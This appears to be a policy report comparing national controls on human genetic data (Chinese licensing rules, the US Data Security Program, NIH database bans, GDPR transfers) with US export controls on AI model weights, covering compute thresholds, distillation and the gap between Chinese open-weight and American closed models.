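Drug research in China as a whole kept growing. Companies registered 4,900 clinical trials there in 2024, 13.9 percent more than the year before, according to Covington's *China's Drug Regulator Releases Report on Clinical Trial Progress in China* (2025). The number rose to 5,215 in 2025, according to Wu's *China’s Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* (2026). These totals include trials with no foreign partner, so international trials could have declined even as the total rose.

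The revocations don't point to a crackdown either. They rose by 16.2 percent in 2024, but that was only 33 more cases, too few to explain a fall of more than 3,000 licences, and the numbers for 2021 and 2022 were higher. The revocations include voluntary withdrawals, and Song and colleagues found no administrative penalties in any of the four years. They attribute the overall fall partly to applicants withdrawing weak applications. Some researchers may still have been discouraged from applying at all.

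The foreign partners in these figures appear to be mostly drug companies. Song and colleagues list 13 sponsors that each took part in at least 1 percent of the projects in 2023 and 2024. They call all 13 foreign, but their table shows that four have headquarters in China, including the largest, BeiGene. AstraZeneca and Roche come next, with about 4 percent each. The study bases its claim that the United States is still China's main partner on four American companies, which together account for 8.1 percent. About 70 percent of participation belongs to organisations with too few projects to be listed, and the study doesn't give their nationality.

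No university appears on the list. Academic projects rarely qualify for the filing route and have less money for lawyers. The rules could have harmed academic research badly without changing these totals much.

The evidence of a cost is firmer for individual datasets. The China Kadoorie Biobank follows about half a million Chinese adults and has long worked with Oxford University. *Natural selection exerted by historical coronavirus epidemic(s)*, a paper that uses its data, says that Chinese regulations currently constrain the sharing of participants' genetic data. Outsiders have to work with the biobank's researchers or use a remote platform that was due to open in late 2025. This slows independent scientists, who can't download the data to check a result.

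Companies can be shut out of data completely. The sequences from *Clinical and genomic features of Lynch syndrome differ by tumor site*, a study of an inherited cancer risk, are in a Chinese state archive. According to the paper, the regulations require controlled access, and applications are accepted only from academic and other non-profit institutions for non-commercial research. A company developing a test for the condition would have to get data from other patients.

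The health commission finalised its May 2026 draft rules on 11 November. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) says the rules streamline approvals and filings, so the number of licences may well fall again even if the amount of research does not.

### What the Justice Department counted

When the Department of Justice issued the Data Security Program (DSP), it estimated that the rule would cost about $459 million a year. It expected the rule to affect around 3,000 companies that sell data and another 1,500 that have restricted deals with covered persons. About nine in ten of all these companies are small. A small firm would spend about $32,000 a year on compliance and the largest firms about $400,000, but the small firm would probably spend a larger share of its budget. The department accepted that firms might stop selling data if the sales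 didn't cover these costs.

The department says the rule protects well over 100 million Americans. The cost works out at less than $5 per person a year, so even a modest gain in security could justify it. The department called the potential net benefits "extremely high" but never put a value on the security gain. It compared the cost with the $176 billion revenue of the computing and data-hosting industry. Almost any regulation would look cheap by that measure, which also doesn't show the burden on genomics companies, a small part of the economy that faces the strictest bans.

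The $459 million estimate could be too high or too low. It relies on broad industry categories that include many firms the rule won't affect, which raises the figure. It also omits indirect costs, which the department considered too speculative to quantify. It would not count, for example, the harm to patients who wait longer for a drug because the trial's sponsor had to replace a Chinese laboratory, or the loss of a joint study that nobody proposes because lawyers would object.

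Several people commented on the department's first estimate, but the final figures are only slightly lower, mainly because officials corrected rounding errors. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these figures with what companies have spent since April 2025.

### The closed American databases

On 2 April 2025 NIH announced that institutions in the six DSP countries would lose access to its controlled-access repositories. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set the cutoff for 4 April, so researchers had two days' notice. The ban covered 21 databases on genetic variation, cancer, brain diseases and other subjects, according to ScienceInsider's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025). It also halted projects that used the databases and had collaborators in those countries, including some that involved American scientists.

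The DSP did not require NIH's ban, since it exempts federally funded research and covers only commercial deals. NIH cited the DSP when it announced the ban, but the decision was its own, and the $459 million estimate doesn't include the resulting cost to researchers. One of the closed databases, SEER, holds records of cancer cases across the United States and isn't a genome collection.

Chinese scientists used SEER heavily. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* cites a count of 1,566 papers from mainland China between 1999 and August 2020, including 459 in 2019. The count roughly indicates how much work depended on the database, but not how many papers the ban prevented, because some researchers will have turned to data on Chinese patients instead.

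Scientists in the smaller countries may have fewer alternatives. Gladys Maestre, a neuroscientist in Texas who studies Alzheimer's disease with colleagues in Venezuela, told ScienceInsider that the ban "could be really devastating to the few remaining good scientists" in Venezuela. Pedro Antonio Valdés Sosa, who had used one of the databases to study children's brain development at a university in Chengdu, called the ban "a pointless expression of spite".

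*Redefining Medical Publishing in the Artificial Intelligence Era* says that the restrictions seriously harmed Chinese biomedical research, but does not measure the harm. Any measurement would have to separate the effect of the ban from that of worsening relations between China and the United States. *Building a Wall Around Science*, an American economics paper, finds that political tension made ethnically Chinese students 15 percent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes. Scientists in China also cited American research less often, and the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent. If the number of Chinese papers using American data falls after 2025, some of that decline would probably have happened without the ban.

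The best available test of the ban's effect would compare how much Chinese scientists publish using the 21 closed databases and using American data that is still open. If publications fall only for the closed databases, the ban is the likely cause. That comparison may soon become harder, because Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) reports that a US rule planned for December 2026 would bar all federal funding for collaboration with China.

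### European data that stayed in Europe

The clearest European case is a long-running study of type 2 diabetes in Finland, which Francis Collins helped lead while he was director of NIH. Finland's national health institute had shared data with its American partners for years, but stopped after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, because NIH couldn't give the guarantees that the institute thought the law required. The partners and the study stayed the same, so it is reasonable to blame the GDPR, or at least the institute's reading of it.

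NIH had trouble with the standard contracts that most exporters use, which make the recipient answerable to European courts and regulators. American federal agencies say that US law doesn't let them agree to this, though private universities can usually sign. The 2023 Data Privacy Framework doesn't solve the problem, because federal agencies can't join it.

Nobody has a good count of stalled studies. In 2021 three networks of European academies said that the transfer rules had affected more than 5,000 projects involving NIH and European partners in 2019. That figure includes every project that faced the problem, and researchers presumably found a way around it in many of them. It also predates the present framework, so it is a poor guide to how many studies are stuck in late 2026.

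The European partner usually works around this by analysing its own records and sending only group results. This lets the project continue, but the Americans can't explore the data or follow up an odd finding without asking their colleagues to run a new analysis. The partners can also bring in an American university that can sign the contract, though NIH's own scientists may still be unable to see the records.

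### What separate collections do to the results

One reason geneticists want to combine collections is to study rare variants. Suppose one person in 20,000 carries a particular variant. UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers would include around 25 carriers, too few for researchers to learn much about a disease that affects only some of them. If the variant were equally common in China, adding the Kadoorie biobank would double the number of carriers and reduce the statistical error by about 30 percent.

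The second collection also matters because a variant is often more common in one population than in another. A doctor in London may find an unfamiliar variant in a patient of Chinese descent who has a severe inherited disease. If 2 percent of healthy people in China carry the variant, it almost certainly isn't the cause. But a doctor who has only British data, where the variant is almost absent, may suspect it and give the patient the wrong diagnosis or none.

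Risk scores add up the effects of many variants to predict who will get a condition such as heart disease. Scores built on data from Europeans similarly tend to predict less well for everyone else. Chinese controls on genetic data can therefore harm people of Chinese descent abroad, who have no say in those controls.

Export rules only partly explain why genetic data is unrepresentative and fragmented. Researchers recruited mostly people of European ancestry for decades before these rules existed. *Challenges and Recommendations in Establishing National Human Diversity Genomic Projects* (2025) reports that many national genome projects built their own data systems because of local regulations, and that the resulting fragmentation hinders joint research. The paper also cites technical limits, worries about consent and agreements with companies that supplied data, so removing every national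 restriction would still leave dozens of incompatible databases.

### Moving the analysis instead of the data

Federated analysis is the most common technical answer to these problems. Each hospital keeps its records, runs the same program on them, and sends out only totals, averages or updates to a shared model, which a coordinator combines. For a simple study of common variants, this can be nearly as accurate as pooling the records. It works less well for a rare disease, because a total based on two patients is unreliable and can reveal information about them. The hospitals also have to record each diagnosis in the same way.

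*Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* (2025), a Dutch study based on 16 interviews with experts, notes that hospitals already train diagnostic models together without exchanging scans. But it describes the use of federated analysis and similar methods in shared European data systems as "largely theoretical". Some of these methods need a lot of computing power, and hospitals' systems are often incompatible. The European Health Data Space will need both the methods and the systems to work across 27 countries when applications open in 2029.

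Federated training also leaves the finished model vulnerable to the attacks that Knolle and colleagues tested in 2026. Differential privacy reduces that risk but can make a diagnostic model less accurate.

Secure remote access is more mature. Researchers ran large genetic studies on UK Biobank's platform before the leak in April 2026, and the Kadoorie biobank chose the same approach. Researchers have less freedom under this approach, because they have to use the platform's tools and computing power and pay its charges. After the leak, UK Biobank closed access for months, which stopped honest researchers as well as careless ones. Scientists who had downloaded the data under the old system could presumably have kept working.

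Neither method helps scientists who are barred because of their government. NIH closed several services to Chinese institutions, including AnVIL, a cloud platform for analysing genetic data, according to Yicai's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects*. Limits on what users could copy made no difference, because NIH wanted to exclude these users entirely.

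### What the rules may have bought

Supporters of strict rules say that patients share their data only if they trust the system. The experts in the Dutch study worried that patients would hide things from their doctors, avoid treatment or opt out of research in large numbers. If that happened, loose rules could leave researchers with less data than strict ones. But these were experts' predictions, and the experts worried mostly about companies making money from medical records. A ban on sending data abroad wouldn't reassure a Dutch patient who objects to a Dutch drug company using it.

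Domestic databases are a more tangible benefit. According to *Redefining Medical Publishing*, the NIH ban proved the value of China's own investment in scientific data, which now includes 20 national data centres. Researchers on projects sponsored by the National Health Commission deposit all their data. The same paper reports strong support at a Chinese meeting for a national alliance of disease databases, because the country's data is still fragmented. China could have paid for data centres without restricting foreigners, so the controls are only partly responsible for this benefit.

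The rules do give Chinese institutions bargaining power, because foreign drug companies can't use Chinese genetic samples without a local partner. The licence figures show that companies keep accepting the terms, including joint patents. But they might accept these terms even without access to genetic data, because China has a huge drug market and enough patients to fill a trial quickly.

The strongest argument that the controls did little harm is the success of Chinese biotechnology. Foreign companies have been paying more and more for the rights to Chinese drugs. In 2025, for example, Pfizer agreed to pay 3SBio, a company in Shenyang, $1.25 billion upfront for a cancer drug. An industry crippled by the genetic data rules would be unlikely to attract that much money.

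The boom in drug sales abroad doesn't show that the rules helped, because Chinese companies benefited from cheaper trials, faster approvals and years of heavy investment. The boom also continued after the 2023 Rules loosened parts of the system. A company that buys a drug mainly needs the patents, the manufacturing details and evidence that the drug works, which it can often get without a large collection of Chinese genomes. The sales show that a country can restrict genetic data and still sell drugs abroad, but they don't measure what happened to academic studies that needed the genomes themselves.

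## How have other governments reacted to the controls?

American and Chinese rules on genetic data can require opposite things of the same company, and Chinese law may penalise it for obeying the American rules. China's clearest retaliation against a genetics company was its 2025 ban on Illumina's sequencing machines, but it was responding to US tariffs rather than to the US data rule, the Data Security Program (DSP). American allies had little reason to fight the DSP, which does not name any of them as a country of concern. They did object loudly to American controls on AI, which restricted them.

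### One study under two laws

Suppose the foreign company in the 600-patient cancer study is American and wants to add the genomes of 400 patients in Boston. Chinese law entitles the Shanghai hospital to full access to the joint research data and a backup copy of it. But the DSP forbids the company to give the hospital the genomes of more than 100 Americans in a commercial deal, whatever security measures are in place.

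The company can probably obey both laws by keeping two datasets and opening only the Chinese one to the hospital. The DSP protects data about Americans, so it gives the company no reason to withhold the Chinese patients' genomes. Since 2023 the Chinese access duty has covered only data produced with Chinese genetic resources, so it shouldn't cover the Boston genomes. Morgan Lewis calls the two laws' demands a direct conflict and gives the example of an American partner that wants a Chinese project's data stored only on US servers, but the laws overlap less than that example suggests.

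The laws conflict if the partners train a diagnostic model on all 1,000 patients, because nobody can divide the finished model by nationality. The hospital could claim the model as a product of research on Chinese samples. If the model could reproduce more than 100 of the American genomes, giving it to the hospital would probably break the DSP, and withholding it might break the Chinese regulation. The partners would do better to train separate models or exchange only group results.

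The DSP's audits may also conflict with Chinese law. When a US hospital lawfully hires a Shenzhen company to run its patient records, the DSP requires a yearly audit, and the auditor may ask for staff lists or access logs kept in Shenzhen. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The auditor is neither, but the Justice Department can demand the audit report, so Morgan Lewis tells Chinese companies to check before they answer. The hospital could avoid some of this conflict by keeping the access logs on its own servers from the start.

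### Laws against obeying foreign laws

China also has several blocking rules, which forbid people to comply with certain foreign laws. The commerce ministry issued one set in January 2021, and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed that June. On 7 April 2026 the State Council added Decree No. 835, a regulation against "unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction" by foreign states. A Shanghai hospital that was refused American genomes could argue that its partner was carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure and sue for its losses under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

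Morgan Lewis says only that obeying the DSP could "potentially trigger scrutiny" under these rules. The DSP singles out China, which supports the hospital's argument. But it mostly restricts what Americans may do with data about Americans, so it is a poor example of one country imposing its law on another. A better example is the clause that makes a French buyer promise not to resell genomes to China.

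### What a company can do

The safest course for a company is to run its Chinese business separately. The Atlantic Council says Chinese rules already push health companies towards a "China-for-China" design for AI, with local data and local systems. The company then has two smaller datasets instead of one large one.

Yin (2026) reports in *Closing uncertainty in China life sciences transactions* that Chinese deals often rely on storage in China, remote access or anonymised data. These methods help companies comply with the Chinese rules but do little for deals involving American genomes, because the US Data Security Program (DSP) treats remote access as access and covers anonymised data. The Atlantic Council recommends federated training, but this may still need Chinese approval, since Yin warns that officials can count algorithm training as foreign participation in the use of genetic resources.

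Companies can use contracts to spread the legal risk. Drug companies now include limits on sharing data with covered persons in their trial agreements. Buyers make Chinese approvals a condition of closing a deal, or license a drug first and buy shares later. The law firm Morgan Lewis also advises the parties to agree who is liable if something goes wrong. But no contract can authorise a breach of either country's law, so a company with a dataset it can't split may have to drop part of the project.

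The trade in medicines has continued despite these measures. Yin reports that Chinese companies' licensing deals abroad reached a record $137.7 billion in 2025 and passed $60 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

### Retaliation or coincidence?

Illumina, a Californian company, is the largest maker of DNA sequencing machines. On 4 February 2025, as a new US tariff on Chinese goods took effect, China's commerce ministry put Illumina on its "unreliable entity list". The ministry accused it of breaking off normal dealings with Chinese companies and discriminating against them. On 4 March, when the United States raised the tariff again, the ministry banned Illumina from selling sequencers to China. It lifted the ban that November, after the two presidents agreed a trade truce.

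The dates and the truce strongly suggest that the ban was retaliation for tariffs. Chinese officials may have picked Illumina because of American pressure on BGI, and the ban also helped MGI, a Chinese rival of Illumina that grew out of BGI. But the ministry did not cite the DSP, which hadn't yet taken effect.

American pressure on Chinese biotech was already growing before the DSP. Nye and Sun report that the US restricted trade with three BGI companies in 2023 and named BGI Genomics and MGI as Chinese military companies in January 2025. The best-known measure is the BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of a defence bill. The version the House of Representatives approved in 2024 named five Chinese companies, but the final act names none and leaves the government to designate "biotechnology companies of concern".

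The BIOSECURE Act restricts federal agencies' contracts with "companies of concern", but it doesn't stop an American drug company from hiring one with its own money (Morgan Lewis, *US-China Biotech Transactions*, 2026). In June 2026 the Defense Department added several more prominent biotech firms to its list of Chinese military companies. Being listed doesn't make them companies of concern under the act, but Morgan Lewis says that many businesses treat it as a warning and that boards have become more nervous about Chinese partners.

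Members of Congress want to go further. On 12 June two of them announced a draft bill that could restrict American companies from licensing certain biotechnology from China. On 30 June one of them, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, sent the letters to five drug companies about their Chinese trials. The letters also raised the possible transfer of intellectual property. A House spending committee wants the Food and Drug Administration to refuse data from Chinese trial sites, but its request isn't binding.

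Some Chinese measures came soon after American ones, but timing is often the only evidence of a link.

| Chinese measure | What came before it | Evidence of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Illumina's sequencers, March 2025 | A US tariff increase the same day | Strong, and China lifted the ban after a trade truce |
| Decree No. 835 on foreign jurisdiction, April 2026 | Years of US sanctions, export controls and data rules | Responds to foreign laws in general, with no specific link to the DSP |
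| Decree No. 837 on Chinese investment abroad, June 2026 | The BIOSECURE Act, six months earlier | Timing only |
| Looser genetic data rules, drafted in May 2026 | The same | None, since they make foreign research easier |

Decree No. 837 makes it harder for Chinese biotech companies to set up offshore firms that hold their technology. The State Council published it on 1 June, before the draft bill and Moolenaar's letters, so it can't be a reply to either. China also loosened its genetic rules while American pressure was rising, which is the best evidence that the two countries aren't simply retaliating against each other.

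### Does China take in foreign data while keeping its own?

Nye and Sun accuse China of an "asymmetric closed-door" strategy. Chinese scientists can download DNA sequences from GenBank, an American public database, without restriction, while foreigners need a Chinese partner and usually a licence to work with Chinese data. Reuters also found that the China National GeneBank, which BGI runs, held genetic data on more than 500 women who had taken BGI's prenatal test abroad. After Reuters published its findings, Britain required BGI to register the test, and regulators in several countries opened data protection reviews.

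Chinese officials answer that Washington politicises data and stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. They point to the Global Data Security Initiative, which China launched in 2020. In it, China asks governments not to make their companies bring home data collected overseas, and not to use companies to obtain data held in another country without that country's permission.

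The American complaint about unequal access is accurate, though less so since the National Institutes of Health closed its controlled databases to China in 2025. The evidence that large amounts of foreign data flow into China is much weaker. Five hundred women are a tiny share of the more than eight million who had taken the tests, and Nye and Sun accept that nobody outside China knows how much foreign data reaches it. The Chinese initiative isn't very reassuring, because it is voluntary and China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

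China's own rules have also discouraged partners outside the United States. The Atlantic Council cites an April 2025 Reuters report that Chinese data protection rules had led major European research funders to pause some joint work.

### Have other countries copied China?

Nye and Sun say that no other country has a system like China's. Several of the other countries described here have some of its parts, but none has all of them.

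India has required a government committee to review international health research since 1997, a year before China's first national rules. In 2016 it eased exports of human samples for commercial purposes. In January 2025 it opened a collection of about 10,000 Indian genomes to researchers, who have to apply for access through a state data centre. India's general privacy law of 2023 allows personal data to leave the country unless the government has restricted transfers to the destination, which is closer to the American approach than the Chinese one.

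South Africa requires a permit to send human samples abroad and, since 2018, a standard agreement that covers how the parties will share any benefits. In 2019 Stellenbosch University demanded that the Sanger Institute in Britain return African DNA samples, after whistleblowers alleged that the institute planned to commercialise a product based on them without proper permission. The institute denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 a Kenyan court suspended the sharing of health data under a new aid agreement with the United States, in a case brought over privacy.

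A 2019 law in the United Arab Emirates requires health data to stay in the country, with exceptions. The government also has a commercial reason to keep the data there, because it is sequencing its citizens' genomes on a large scale and wants to build a medical industry on the results.

These countries show little sign of having imitated China. India acted first, and African governments had their own complaints about foreign scientists who took samples and gave little in return. The international treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources covers plants, animals and microbes but not people, so each country has had to write its own rules. Poorer countries have less bargaining power than China, because drug companies can more easily do without their markets.

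### The second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States' AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, put 18 close allies in a first tier with almost unlimited access to advanced AI chips. Arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia were in a third tier and got none. Most countries were in the second tier, where the limit for each was about 50,000 leading chips over three years, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025). Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards this limit (Notes from Poland, 2025).

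The rule put ten EU member states in the first tier and 17 in the second, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and Austria. Members of the European Parliament complained that this divided the single market and endangered a common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The Baltic foreign ministers made the same point in their *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the rule also treated NATO allies unequally.

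The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The complaints about the rule were mainly about chips, and its limits on exporting model weights attracted much less attention.

In Washington, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the US diffusion rule gave second-tier countries a reason to build on open models, which would help China as the biggest supplier. Seven Republican senators made a similar case in April 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The government dropped the rule before anyone had to comply, so nobody could see whether countries would have switched.

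The allies' complaints influenced at least the official explanation for dropping the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", Kharon reports. Chip companies such as Nvidia had also lobbied against it. In August 2025 the EU promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern", according to The Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers*. European governments had objected much more to their own place in the system than to keeping chips from China.

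### Europe loses Fable and Mythos

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no tiers for different foreign users, so it treated a French hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence service. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

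On 14 June the European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). It accepted that the models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, so it was disputing whom the order excluded rather than the need for precautions. The Commission's spokesman also called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its "technological sovereignty" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). By this the Commission means relying less on foreign technology.

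According to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that France wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and Britain asked for an exemption and was refused. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that the British MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too heavily on particular models, according to Kim's *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026).

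France also announced changes four days after the order. Its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that civil servants would get a tool based on AI from the French company Mistral, and that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French firm to replace the American company Palantir. Officials had probably been working on both decisions before the order, because governments rarely choose an intelligence supplier in four days. The European Commission's package on technological sovereignty and Canada's national AI strategy came out before the order. The order increased political support for plans that already existed.

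Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led talks at the G7 summit that week on giving allies access through "trusted partners". On 26 June the US government restored Mythos to a selected group of organisations, all of them American, Chatham House says. The commerce secretary withdrew the order four days later but kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Allied governments therefore depend on an arrangement between Anthropic and the US government in which they have no formal say.

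### Lasting harm or a brief scare?

Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, expects the distrust to last (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). He recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The government later added safeguards and disclosed more about its surveillance, but Europe's highest court still struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. An order that treats every foreigner as a risk could do similar damage to sales of American AI.

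*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) argues that the immediate harm was small. European companies could use a comparable OpenAI model or open models a few months behind, and few public services depended on American AI yet. The main exception was defence against hackers. But about a week after the article was published, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. A European company can't count on a second American supplier if the same government can restrict both.

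Shamir wants Europe to host more of the data centres that American developers need, so that cutting Europe off would cost those developers money. That might make a future order less likely, but it wouldn't block one. The June order worked because Anthropic has to obey the US government, and it would still have to if its models ran in Europe.

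## Would the same methods work for model weights and training data?

Genetic data is easier to control than AI models. Anyone can count the people in a file of genomes, but it is much harder to define which AI models are dangerous. A rival state also can't get the same population's genomes from someone else, whereas rivals can build similar AI models within months. Export rules couldn't hold back training data taken from public web pages, but a government could control some small sets of virus measurements in much the same way as genomes.

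### Counting people and counting computation

To apply the American limit of 100 genomes, a company only has to count the people in a file. ECCN 4E091, the US control on model weights, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Officials couldn't get that figure from a weights file, which shows how many weights the model has but not how much data the developer trained it on. They would have to trust the developer's records or estimate it.

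A count of people also keeps its meaning, since a file on 100 people will still cover 100 people in 2040, even if better tools let someone learn more from it. But the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year as developers improve their methods and data. The best guess in a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

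The table applies these rates to a model that needed exactly 10^26 operations in January 2025, when the US government published its rule.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Operations needed in January 2026 | Operations needed in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

At the middle rate, a developer could have matched that model with about a seventieth of the threshold by November 2026, when the Commerce Department removed the control.

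Real models fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months later and took about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly 1/86 as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's combined measure of ability and Grok 4 scored 147.4, a difference within the margin of error.

Grok 4 may have been inefficient. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so the American control would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch AI labels its figures for both models speculative.

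Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold from one way of averaging its results and 16-fold from the median. Few developers publish their training costs, and most estimates leave out much of the later training that modern models receive.

Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern model design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in very small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If most progress works like that, a small developer will catch up more slowly than the averages suggest.

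A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because developers keep building larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) gives a median forecast of 7 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Officials would therefore spend more time each year on ordinary models, and would still miss efficient ones that fall below the threshold.

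Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would let more capable models through. Lowering it to 10^25 floating-point operations, the figure the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk", would cover many more models. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level.

A government could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. That would suit a rule meant to protect a commercial lead, because the rule would stop covering older models as rivals caught up. It would be a mistake in a rule against biological weapons, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a better model appears.

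Testing what each model can do would measure the danger more directly, but tests also become outdated. Models soon reach the top score, and developers can train for a known test. A computing threshold is probably best used to decide which models officials should test, with restrictions based on the results.

### Which differences help and which hurt

| | Genetic data on a population | Weights of a leading model | Effect on AI control |
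|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | Many hospitals, laboratories and testing companies | A few developers and the data centres they use | Easier |
| Equipment needed | Ordinary computers for many analyses | Specialised chips | Easier |
| Value of a partial copy | Often high | Usually low | Easier |
| Useful life | Decades | Months as a leading model, but longer as a dangerous one | Mixed |
| Substitutes | None that fully replaces it | Similar models from rivals | Harder |
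| What remote users can learn | Results about the group | Answers that can help train a rival model | Harder |
| Deliberate publication | Rare for a large national collection | Common | Harder |

The small number of developers is the biggest advantage for a regulator. Officials could know the security staff at every leading American AI company by name, which they could never do for every hospital that stores blood samples. But a developer that serves customers around the world may keep copies of its weights in many data centres, and each copy needs protection.

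A control on a leading AI model may only need to delay access, because the model could lose most of its commercial advantage within six months. A six-month delay hardly matters to a state that wants a population's genomes, because the data will be just as accurate when it arrives.

Delay also helps with security. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards. A control on weights could therefore be worth having even if it failed after a year, though such a failure would be a disaster for a genetic data rule.

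The need for chips gives less protection than it seems to, because a thief could use a model that they lacked the chips to train. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

### How AI capabilities spread

The simplest way for model weights to pass out of a country's control is for the developer to publish them, which it can't later undo. When AISI tested recent open models, the models' safeguards provided little protection.

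Distillation, or training on another model's answers, doesn't require a copy of the weights. The researcher Chris McGuire says in a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that a company may send a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions. Distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of the original's training computation. DistilBERT was small, though, and McGuire says that distillation can replace only part of the work of training a leading model.

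The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly on data taken from American models in this way. McGuire adds that Kimi K3 often calls itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. That alone is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude, and any developer that collects web pages will pick some of it up.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, and even one theft could be impossible to reverse. Barnett argues that a state that deleted every copy of a model might still be unable to prove it to others.

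Rivals can also develop the same abilities independently, with their own data and published research. This isn't possible with genetic data, because a laboratory in Beijing can't work out the genomes of people in Boston without their DNA or data about it. A licence requirement for closed weights restricts lawful transfers and may lead to better security against theft, but it does nothing to stop independent development or publication, and little to stop distillation.

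### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them and the best closed American models is a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. The measure is imprecise because some open models are American and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for open models in the first part of 2026, and its earlier comparison found three. In July, McGuire estimated a longer gap of six to eight months for China as a whole.

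Chinese models seem to be further behind in hacking, the ability that most worried US officials in 2026. In July, AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best of these was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so there is little sign the gap closed over the summer.

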